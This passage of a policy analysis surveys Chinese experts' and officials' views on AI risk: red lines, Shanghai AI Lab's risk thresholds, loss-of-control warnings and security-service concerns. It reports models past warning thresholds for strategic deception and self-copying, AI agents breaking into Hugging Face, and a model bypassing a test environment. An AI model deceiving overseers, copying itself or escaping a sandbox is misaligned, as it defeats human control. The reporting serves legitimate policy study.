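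Xue Lan, a policy scholar, is more concerned with whether governments could respond. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. That year he also led the drafting of a Chinese report that described AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits every country whether or not it helped pay for it. Countries tend to underfund such goods. On the Sanders panel, Xue called the existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI fragmented and less effective than they should be.

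The English-language literature contains less of Zhang Ya-Qin's own reasoning than of the others', and his position appears mainly in joint work. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and he signed the Beijing statement on red lines described below.

### How soon, and what to do

Zhang Bo called the weaknesses of AI an immediate worry even before ChatGPT appeared. He meant biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and in 2022 he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Yao said in July 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than expected. Huang's forecast has hardly changed. In 2015 he expected AGI around 2045, and in 2024 he thought it was about twenty years away. Zeng told the Security Council that the risk of extinction exists in both the short and long term.

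If Huang is right about 2045 and Zeng is right that making superintelligence safe may take decades, there is little time to spare, even if that date seems distant.

Huang and Zeng both signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 Huang preferred to speed up defenses, telling an interviewer that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build a stronger shield. He did not renounce the letter and credited it with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime. Huang has also called for investing as much in managing risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. His own academy has produced little safety research.

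Zhou Bowen has put more resources behind his view at Shanghai AI Lab. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, as on a 45-degree line. The slogan does not specify whether a developer should hold back the model or spend more on safety when safety falls behind.

Zhou and his co-authors also sorted safety techniques into three layers. The lowest trains a model to behave roughly as intended, the middle one lets people intervene in what it does, and the highest has the model reflect on its own actions and values. The profile's author notes that some of these techniques are still research goals and that the scheme is far from a plan for making AGI safe. The author is also unconvinced by SafeWork-R1, a model that the laboratory presents as safe by design, because its training looks much like the standard recipe, but says the laboratory has one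 of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers.

Others want more legal controls. Zhang Bo favors legal penalties for deliberate misuse, and testing and supervision throughout development to prevent accidents. He also thinks governments should restrict machines that surpass human intelligence. Shortly before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Yao and several other Chinese academics endorsed a more detailed list of proposals. It included an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, procedures for immediate shutdown, and a rule that developers spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety.

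These proposals would be familiar to safety researchers in London or San Francisco. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. CNA notes that, unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies and relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing.

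### Red lines and yellow lines

Yao is one of the main organizers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that included a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The statement from that meeting set out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four lines.

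The rule on deception follows from Yao's reasoning, because the other four rules are useless if a model can hide a violation. Commercial plans are most likely to conflict with the rule on self-improvement. Zhipu hopes for a "fully self-training" model, which would comply with that rule only if people kept approving and assisting the process.

By the time the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, its members believed that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. The group's earlier statement had focused on what AI must not do. In the new one, the Shanghai Consensus, signatories called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers to invest in systems that are safe by design. Neither statement is binding, and both leave the hardest practical problem,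 how one country would check another's compliance, to later work.

In the same month, Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, that came closer to an operating procedure. Its red line marks an unacceptable level of danger, and a yellow line before it serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

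The laboratory then tested about twenty Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line. Most were past the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models were past it for strategic deception or for copying themselves. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the results were similar to those of Western laboratories despite the difference in political systems. The results date from the summer of 2025, and newer models have done worse on a related measure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the indices in its own monitoring project had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold.

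### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association is the group's main institutional achievement. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to scientists' concerns in the late 2010s and, more directly, to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Chinese experts with contacts abroad began to want a similar institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically.

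Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi announced his own network in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide that mentioned a national network. In February 2025, an association of existing institutions launched at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Because it was a coalition, the government did not have to choose a single winner. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its most prominent public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a security studies center at the university, though the association's website does not mention her.

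The association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. At its launch it proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", as well as ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. France and India had announced safety institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control, so the Chinese association was closer to the original British idea in this respect.

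The association had far fewer resources than the British institute, which began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association, and no sign that it would test models itself, though some of its members do. Fu said it had government support, but it is unclear which ministry provided it. Its website was available only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

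Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's leading experts seem worried about catastrophe, while the government probably backed them mostly to gain a place in global discussions. Either motive could explain the association's conference speeches. The two would conflict if the association asked for rules that slowed Chinese companies down, which it has not done. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, and companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was missing.

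### Little money, good access

One reason to doubt these scientists' political influence is that they are few and have few resources. The best evidence for this is ChinaTalk's reporting on charitable giving. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to health and education. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, so one or two sympathetic donors could in principle fund an entire field, but the 2016 Charity Law steers donors towards causes that the state already approves.

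Foreign money is not an easy substitute. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but within a few years they were getting about the same share from domestic sources. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. There is no comparable figure for China, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that national donation totals do not show how much reaches independent researchers. Western donors almost certainly give more than Chinese donors, but how much more is a guess.

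The shortage affects who does the work more than whether it gets done. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab alone accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. China mostly lacks small nonprofits where a young researcher can spend years on an idea that no ministry or company has asked for. ChinaTalk's writer remembers that many ideas now close to the mainstream sounded like science fiction in 2019. A Chinese field made up of professors and state laboratories may be slower to find new ideas of this kind.

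Those same professors can reach officials whom a small nonprofit could not. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Yao has received a letter from Xi. In 2021, the science ministry committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's World AI Conference that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

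Some of the advisers with this access also help write standards and reports. Zhou's working group on AI safety standards has vice-chairs from the industry ministry's think tank and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize each other's test results. Zeng is leading a report on frontier AI for the World Internet Conference (2026), and Xue is one of the advisers to the committee behind it. The internet regulator runs that conference, so the report can easily reach the officials who write China's AI rules.

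The scientists have had much less effect on companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and that only nine models had results available by launch. Some companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control, the danger these scientists have warned about most, had stagnated.

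## Those who see falling behind or wasted investment as the greater danger

Many influential people in China think it is too early to base policy on superintelligence, because they worry more about other problems. Some officials and industry figures fear that China will fall behind the United States. Some scientists and economists think the country is overspending on a technology that will disappoint, or that machines will take people's jobs. These worries can conflict, since a government that fears falling behind will want to spend more on AI than one that fears waste.

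### Development as the greatest security

The best-known version of the development-first argument comes from Yin Hejun, the science minister. According to The Economist, he used an old Party slogan, that development is the greatest source of security, to press for faster progress in 2024. Yin gave more of his reasoning that November in a People's Daily article, *强化科技创新对高质量发展的根本支撑* ("Strengthening innovation's fundamental support for high-quality development"). He repeated Xi's formula that security is the precondition for development and development guarantees security. He complained that some countries were suppressing China's high-tech industries, and concluded that China must hold its technological lifeline in its own hands.

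The article is about technology in general. Applied to AI, its argument is that however carefully a country regulates AI at home, it is not secure if it depends on foreign chips or models, because a foreign government can cut off the supply.

Other writers connect AI with international power. According to an April 2025 article on the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba, whoever takes the lead in AI will have more say in the world and a basis for lasting stability at home. The academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, whose work Arcesati and Creemers discuss, argued that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony, and that generative AI would divide the world into haves and have-nots. Xi has spoken of a chance to "overtake on the curve", or pass the leaders during a technological change, but Huang and Yao thought this would be difficult. They feared falling behind in AI, but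 they also worried that it would bring crime and mass unemployment.

Zhu Songchun's comparison of AI with "Two Bombs, One Satellite" implies that the state should not leave catching up in AI to the market. Under Mao, a poor and isolated China concentrated scientists and money on nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite because its leaders thought the country could not be safe without them, and the comparison treats AI as equally important. But it overlooks the worry about loss of control, which is that an AI system, unlike a bomb, might act without orders. Zhu also has an interest in the matter. He runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the backing of the city government and the science ministry, according to Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

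China has delayed products even while putting development first. CNA points out that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules.

### The "AI+" targets and company ambitions

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 turns the development-first position into numerical targets. It aims for the adoption rates Lee cites, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets a further milestone for 2035. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025), the plan contains six key actions, in areas such as research, industry and people's well-being, and eight kinds of supporting work.

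These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. Ministries could probably meet many of them with existing models, so a pause at the frontier would not necessarily get in the way. This fits Xi's instruction to "prioritize practical application", which appears in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*

Johnson disagrees with this interpretation, arguing that the Party treats AGI research and wide adoption as inseparable parts of one strategy. The evidence is good for some local governments. Beijing's city government called in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai named embodied and brain-inspired intelligence among the subfields of its AGI programme in 2025. The evidence for the national government is weaker. Johnson counts a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as a step towards AGI, but the relevant passage is about "general large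 models" (*tongyong da moxing*) and industry-specific ones, and *tongyong* can simply mean general-purpose. The quotations from the "AI+" plan concern agents, devices and models for science, which a government might ask for even if it only wanted better factories and hospitals.

Company leaders are more open about wanting to go further. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. His statement is direct evidence against Thibodeau's impression that Chinese companies do not expect superintelligence. The remarks from Zhipu and Tencent about self-training models also suggest companies regard self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal.

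### Safety calls as containment

Amodei published his slowdown essay on 12 September 2026. The next day an editorial in Global Times, a tabloid under People's Daily, called it a "Cold War playbook". The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, in *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), lists the measures the editorial objected to: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, action against "distillation" (training smaller models on the answers of more advanced ones), and better security against the theft of model weights (the parameters that hold what a model has learned).

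On 14 September, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The editorial said the companies aimed to blunt China's advance, win favorable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

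The foreign ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would serve no one, and that AI's development "bears on the well-being of all humanity". Another spokesman, Lin Jian, had already used that sentence at a July briefing, where he answered a question about China's AI diplomacy and condemned "technological blockade" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Guo was largely repeating a standing position, so we can infer little from his reply about what the ministry thought of Amodei's essay itself.

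The charge is partly accurate, since Amodei did ask for the ban on sales. Stan reports that Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. On the commercial accusation, Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026) cites a similar complaint from the French AI company Mistral.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes the most detailed case about motives. Amodei's essay came out the day after Reuters reported Anthropic's plans for what could be the largest share sale in history. Anthropic had also committed to buying more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years, and OpenAI endorsed the slowdown soon after releasing a new model. One analyst added that established companies can afford outside audits more easily than small ones. These facts are consistent with hypocrisy, but also with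 a company that believes in the danger and will not stop alone, which is roughly Anthropic's stated position. Neither explanation settles whether the danger is real, since people can profit from a true warning.

Some versions of the charge that the US is trying to contain China cannot be disproved by any American policy, because they count both slowing AI down and refusing to slow it down as containment. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the Global Times reporter Qi Xijia (2026) interviewed experts who said that American companies wanted a slowdown to contain China, and that American officials opposed a moratorium for the same reason.

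ChinaTalk's explanation for this suspicion is that analysts in Beijing search American balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot, and often miss that many Americans sincerely believe what they say. ChinaTalk recounts a meeting at a machine learning conference with a well-informed Chinese attendee who found it almost implausible that Amodei supported export controls simply because he wanted democracies to lead in a powerful technology.

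The suspicion extends to safety measures that don't slow AI development. When Anthropic limited access to a model with strong hacking abilities, a commentary on the website China-US Focus called the arrangement an exclusive AI club and concluded that China urgently needed its own technology.

State media did not deny that AI is dangerous. Chen Qingrui wrote in Global Times that declaring a winner in the AI race would not make shared risks disappear (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). The China Daily columnist Zhou Shuchun granted that fears of AI outpacing human control were "not entirely unfounded" (*AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes*, 2026).

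Chinese state media also hinted at terms that China might accept. Xinhua called a global timeout unfair and unrealistic, and argued that the front-runner should slow down first. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that about two weeks before Amodei's essay, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said substantive talks would require Washington to prove that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. These may be bargaining positions rather than beliefs. Washington could find out by meeting the condition and seeing whether Beijing negotiates or raises another objection.

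### Doubts about large models

Other Chinese experts think today's AI justifies neither the hopes nor the fears. Fu quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complains that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator (CAC), says large models are overhyped and still fall well short of being real production tools. The CAC also oversees the framework that warns about loss of control, but an official can find current models unimpressive and still want rules for later ones.

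The most thorough collection of such criticism is *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It gathers public statements by senior scientists at China's leading AI institutes, who complained that large language models learn from text rather than from acting in the world, use too much data and computing power, and do not detect their own errors.

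Zhu was among the harshest critics. He compared the achievements of Chinese large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. His alternative is an agent called Tong Tong, which began as a simulated baby in a room with toys. His team later gave it an apartment, a family and a town, with harder tasks at each stage. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds.

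Hannas and colleagues also checked whether published research matched the public statements. They searched for papers since 2021, with mainly Chinese authors, on both AGI and large language models. They found 35 in CSET's database and another 43 through a web search. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on problems that keep large models from becoming general.

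These examples show that such research exists, but not how common it is, because an expert chose them from papers that the search had already narrowed to this debate. Some of the 24 are also weak evidence of doubt. For example, a researcher with complete faith in large models might have written the survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt, or the paper on adapting large models more efficiently.

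Three of the study's critics of large models, Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, also warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Huang thinks AGI will need to process several senses in real time, and Zeng is building a system that imitates the brain. They expect machines to become very capable, though not through language models alone. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, similarly thinks that making models larger still has a long way to go but does not guarantee AGI.

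All these statements predate January 2025, and some are now less accurate. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that large models have weak logical reasoning, which is much less true of the models of late 2026. The complaint that models lack experience of the physical world is harder to settle, because it concerns how they learn rather than a particular task they fail at.

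### Duplicated investment and lost jobs

The economists who warn about AI investment have seen the same pattern in other industries. Local governments offer tax breaks or invest directly, many provinces build the same thing, and the country ends up with more capacity than it needs. Fu cites solar panels, electric vehicles and semiconductors as precedents. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, warns that blind local support for new industries risks significant overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that provinces do not all need to duplicate each other's work, and that a rush into AI could leave bad debts. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little importance in the national AI industry, nevertheless said that the region "cannot be absent" from the field.

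Xi has raised the same problem. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, he questioned whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. This is better evidence of the top leadership's concern than experts' remarks are, but his question was about where the investment goes, and Pan's and Tan's criticisms are similar. A planner who agreed with all three might concentrate scarce chips in a few strong laboratories, which could speed up progress at the frontier.

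Other economists doubt the returns more generally. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University sees AI as a new case of the Solow paradox, in which heavy investment in computers did not show up in productivity figures. The Tencent Research Institute has argued that much of the GDP growth linked to AI comes from the investment itself. Fu puts AI-related spending at less than 1% of China's GDP, compared with roughly a third for real estate. On those figures, losing all of that AI spending would do far less damage than the property slump, though a province that borrowed heavily for data centers could still be in trouble.

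Cai Fang, a labor economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more worried about workers. He has studied China's rapid installation of industrial robots and says that technological progress has no "trickle down effect on employment", contrary to the common argument that cheaper production creates new demand and therefore new jobs. Nie Huihua of Renmin University thinks that AI benefits business owners rather than workers, and Li Tao of Beijing Normal University wants an "employment-first" strategy, which could include better unemployment insurance and pensions.

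Xu Yao and Li Qiu argue in *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (2025) that technological leadership is no longer enough and that China must also deal with imbalances in employment. According to *Technological trade-offs*, state media were expressing confidence by April 2026 that China could both deploy AI and protect jobs.

The experts who ask for better pensions are not asking for a slowdown in frontier research, and better pensions would not cause one. But AI could cause mass unemployment without becoming superintelligent, so someone who finds talk of human extinction fanciful can still think AI is very dangerous.

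### How near is self-improving AI?

Chan attributes the low priority of runaway AI in China mainly to timing. American company leaders think a takeoff, the point at which recursive self-improvement becomes too fast for people to control, might be close, while Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, think it is far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree with the Chinese companies, so they concentrate on supply chains and adoption.

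Computing power matters because ideas for better AI need testing. An AI system might propose a thousand changes to a model's training, but developers learn which ones work only by running experiments on chips. With few chips, the feedback loop would be weaker even if the AI researchers were excellent. The shortage continues. In August 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) still described an industry adapting to limits on computing power.

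The chip shortage is a good reason for Chinese engineers not to expect a takeoff in their own laboratories, but it doesn't rule one out at American companies, which have many more chips. If an American company achieved one first, China would face a system that its makers might not control and a lead that China might never close.

The camps also do not divide neatly by when they expect AGI. Huang worries about AGI although he does not expect it until around 2045. A text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research gives a similar estimate of ten or even twenty years, but lists models that improve their own next version as a coming trend.

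Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match him within a year at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips. Because this work is part of building AI, he is predicting a small piece of recursive self-improvement.

Another explanation for official calm is that many policymakers think they could stop a dangerous AI when it appeared. CNA reports that they generally regard AI as governable through standards and state oversight. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical response in which Beijing would shut down a rogue system, cut off the internet and round up those responsible. Officials who believe this would work would not be very alarmed to hear that a takeoff was near, though a failed shutdown might alarm them a great deal. Their confidence is also at odds with the practice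 of Chinese developers, who release many models with open weights that anyone can download. A blackout in China would not switch off copies running abroad.

Several developments in 2026 make it harder to argue that self-improving AI is far away. On 14 September, the day of China Daily's editorial, a Chinese standards body released an updated AI safety framework. It described AI as tending towards "recursive self-improvement" and called for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress escaped human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The CAC guided the drafting, so an important part of the government accepts Amodei's technical concern. However, the quoted passages give no timeline for the danger.

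Chinese models have also been catching up, which weakens Chan's point about slower progress. Qi Xijia's article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Global Times has an obvious interest in that figure. Three days later Xinhua, which was arguing that the leader should slow down first, wrote that the United States sat "comfortably at the apex" of computing power and algorithms. Both descriptions may be partly right, because a company can nearly match its rivals' results by building on their methods and still lack the chips to make the next advance itself.

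The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face is weaker evidence. Zhou, the China Daily columnist, wrote that it showed frontier models gradually gaining the ability to improve themselves. The break-in took independence and hacking skill, so it is relevant to whether people can control AI, but it does not show that AI can build better AI. CNA reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials can hardly treat such escapes as a purely American problem.

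Different doubters would need different evidence to change their minds. Those who cite the chip shortage would probably be most persuaded if a Chinese lab's models did most of the research for their successors on the lab's existing hardware. A larger supply of chips might have a similar effect, so American export controls could slow Chinese AI and also delay Chinese developers' worries about it. Critics of large models would need to see a system built mainly on such a model succeed where they expect it to fail, for instance at learning from experience in the physical world. Tan or Cai might accept all of this and still give priority to bad debts or unemployment.

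Evidence could also reassure some of the scientists who warn about AI. If AI took over most AI research but progress still depended on slow, expensive experiments, Andrew Yao would have less reason to fear that AGI is arriving too fast. Such evidence probably wouldn't reassure Zeng, who objects that nobody has shown how to make superintelligence safe. In February 2026, China Daily published an English version of his People's Daily interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Seven months later, the same newspaper published Zhou's argument for steering AI development rather than slowing it.

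Believing that a takeoff is near could also make people want to go faster. Someone who thinks the first company to achieve it will stay ahead permanently has more reason to race as the date approaches. Officials who put development first would probably accept a slowdown only if they also believed the Americans would keep to one.

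## Party and security bodies that see AI as a threat to political order

China's security officials agree with the development-first camp that the country must not fall behind, and with the worried scientists that AI is dangerous. But they mostly fear that people, many of them foreign, will use AI against the Party. The fullest statement of this view is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the internet regulator (CAC). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before. Chen did not mention such American calls, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated the timing, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*.

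### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen began by making the case for AI, calling it a "strategic industry." He wanted innovation to drive its development, with security as the baseline requirement (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He then listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ reproduced in Chinese.

Chen put political security first. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and he warned that "hostile forces" could reach them with deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts. Such forces had long been able to spread rumors, but AI let them do so cheaply and in bulk. He called this "cognitive warfare" and said it directly threatened China's political system and ideology.

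The next risk was cyberattack. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and carries out both attacks and defense without human help. Attackers would need less skill and money, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk.

Chen's third category was espionage. He said foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blamed Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products, and pointed to security flaws in the open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", which became a craze in early 2026. Outsiders could use these flaws to take over a user's device.

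The fourth risk was monopoly. Chen accused "relevant countries" of using their lead in chips and models to restrict others, through export blacklists, control of technical standards and closed products. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报 interprets this as criticism of the United States in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* ("Chinese state security minister Chen Yixin raises six AI risks").

The fifth risk was damage to social governance, under which Chen discussed opaque algorithms, "poisoned" training data that worsens existing prejudice, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. He wrote that the law kept falling behind. The last risk was a change in warfare, and his example was the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

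None of the six categories is loss of control. In the first three, an AI system does what someone asks, and the danger comes from who is asking. The monopoly risk comes from having too little AI, so slowing AI development would make it worse. Only the fifth is mainly about the technology going wrong. Chen's examples are bias and unclear responsibility, which officials were discussing long before anyone worried about runaway systems.

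Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries instead of a mission shared with them. His remarks to The New York Times appear in *中國國安部長警告* ("China's state security minister warns"), published by 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Gao took the essay as a red line for Xi's talks with Trump, which were due in Washington on 24 September. He thought it meant that Beijing would not trade political security or control of its data for a safety agreement.

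The essay supports Gao's description of its tone, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would concede. Chen runs an intelligence service, and most of the six risks he lists fall within such a service's responsibilities. A health minister would probably have listed different ones. The essay shows what the MSS wants the leadership to worry about, and its publication by another agency suggests the message was not controversial. It does not show how the Politburo ranks these risks against others.

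### Chen's remedies

Chen's first remedy was for the Party to keep overall leadership of AI governance, on the principle that it manages the internet and data, according to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* ("Mainland security minister warns of six AI threats"), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. He then asked agencies to coordinate better and to build AI security into their other security work. A new supervision platform would watch for risks and give early warning, and the authorities would regularly publish guidance on how to avoid them.

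His technological remedies would speed up Chinese AI development. He called for more research on chips, development frameworks and application software. 联合早报 reports that he also called for faster construction of shared data pools and of the network that sends computing work from eastern China to data centers in the country's west. Better domestic chips would make China less exposed to the monopoly he described, but they would also let Chinese companies train more powerful models, which would worry someone like Andrew Yao.

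Chen also wanted laws specifically for AI research, development, use and oversight. These could slow some companies down, but China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) mentions no proposal to cap capabilities or pause training. He ended by calling for public education and international cooperation, and said China would "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers".

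### Tests, filing and labels

China's binding AI rules are older than Chen's essay, but many of them address the danger he put first, harmful content produced in bulk. They include rules for checking what a model produces before the public can use it, identifying the company responsible for the model, and recognizing its output afterwards.

Models are checked against content standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content its service offers, and update it at least monthly. Sample questions, partly written by an organization that helped draft the standards, show what counts as a wrong answer. For instance, a model should answer that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research or public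 art can be a form of extremism.

The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, for exchange programs that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to protect all ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some and praised official efforts. One question to three models is a small test, but the answers from Zhipu and DeepSeek are what one would expect from the sample questions.

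Under the filing rule, a company must register its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model. The regulator then knows which company to contact when a chatbot gives a forbidden answer. Labelling rules require companies to mark AI-generated content, which makes it harder to pass off a fabricated video of a leader as real. Foreign agents would presumably not label their fakes, so the rule does more to control domestic companies than to stop the "hostile forces" in Chen's essay.

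AI security has also moved into higher-level law. According to *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026), a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, included AI security provisions for the first time.

### Three versions of the safety framework

Another official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, does mention loss of control. The CAC guided its drafting, and two bodies under the CAC issued it: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response center. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments of version 2.0 list a much wider group, including government-linked technical institutes, research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei.

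The framework is not legally binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, and within four months TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025, the committee invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. According to The Straits Times, version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's essay appeared.

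According to Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the first version separated risks inherent in AI, such as bias and poor interpretability, from risks in how people use it. That version already mentioned that AI might become uncontrollable, but treated this as a future concern and one of several ethical risks.

Version 2.0 was more specific than 1.0 about several major dangers. Version 1.0 had referred vaguely to AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", while 2.0, a year later, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, noting that criminals could retrain them for harmful purposes. In response, it recommended only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

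The 2025 drafters gave loss of control more prominence by placing it first among their principles. They also became more practical, giving engineers more to act on than a warning about the distant future. Besides circuit breakers, they recommended "one-click control" and human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

By 2026 the drafters were describing how control might be lost, and version 3.0 warns of both recursive self-improvement and deception. Each version therefore presents the danger as closer than the last did, as one would expect if technical advisers were following the research. The committee may also need new material because it revises the document every September, although it could have chosen safer topics than self-improving machines.

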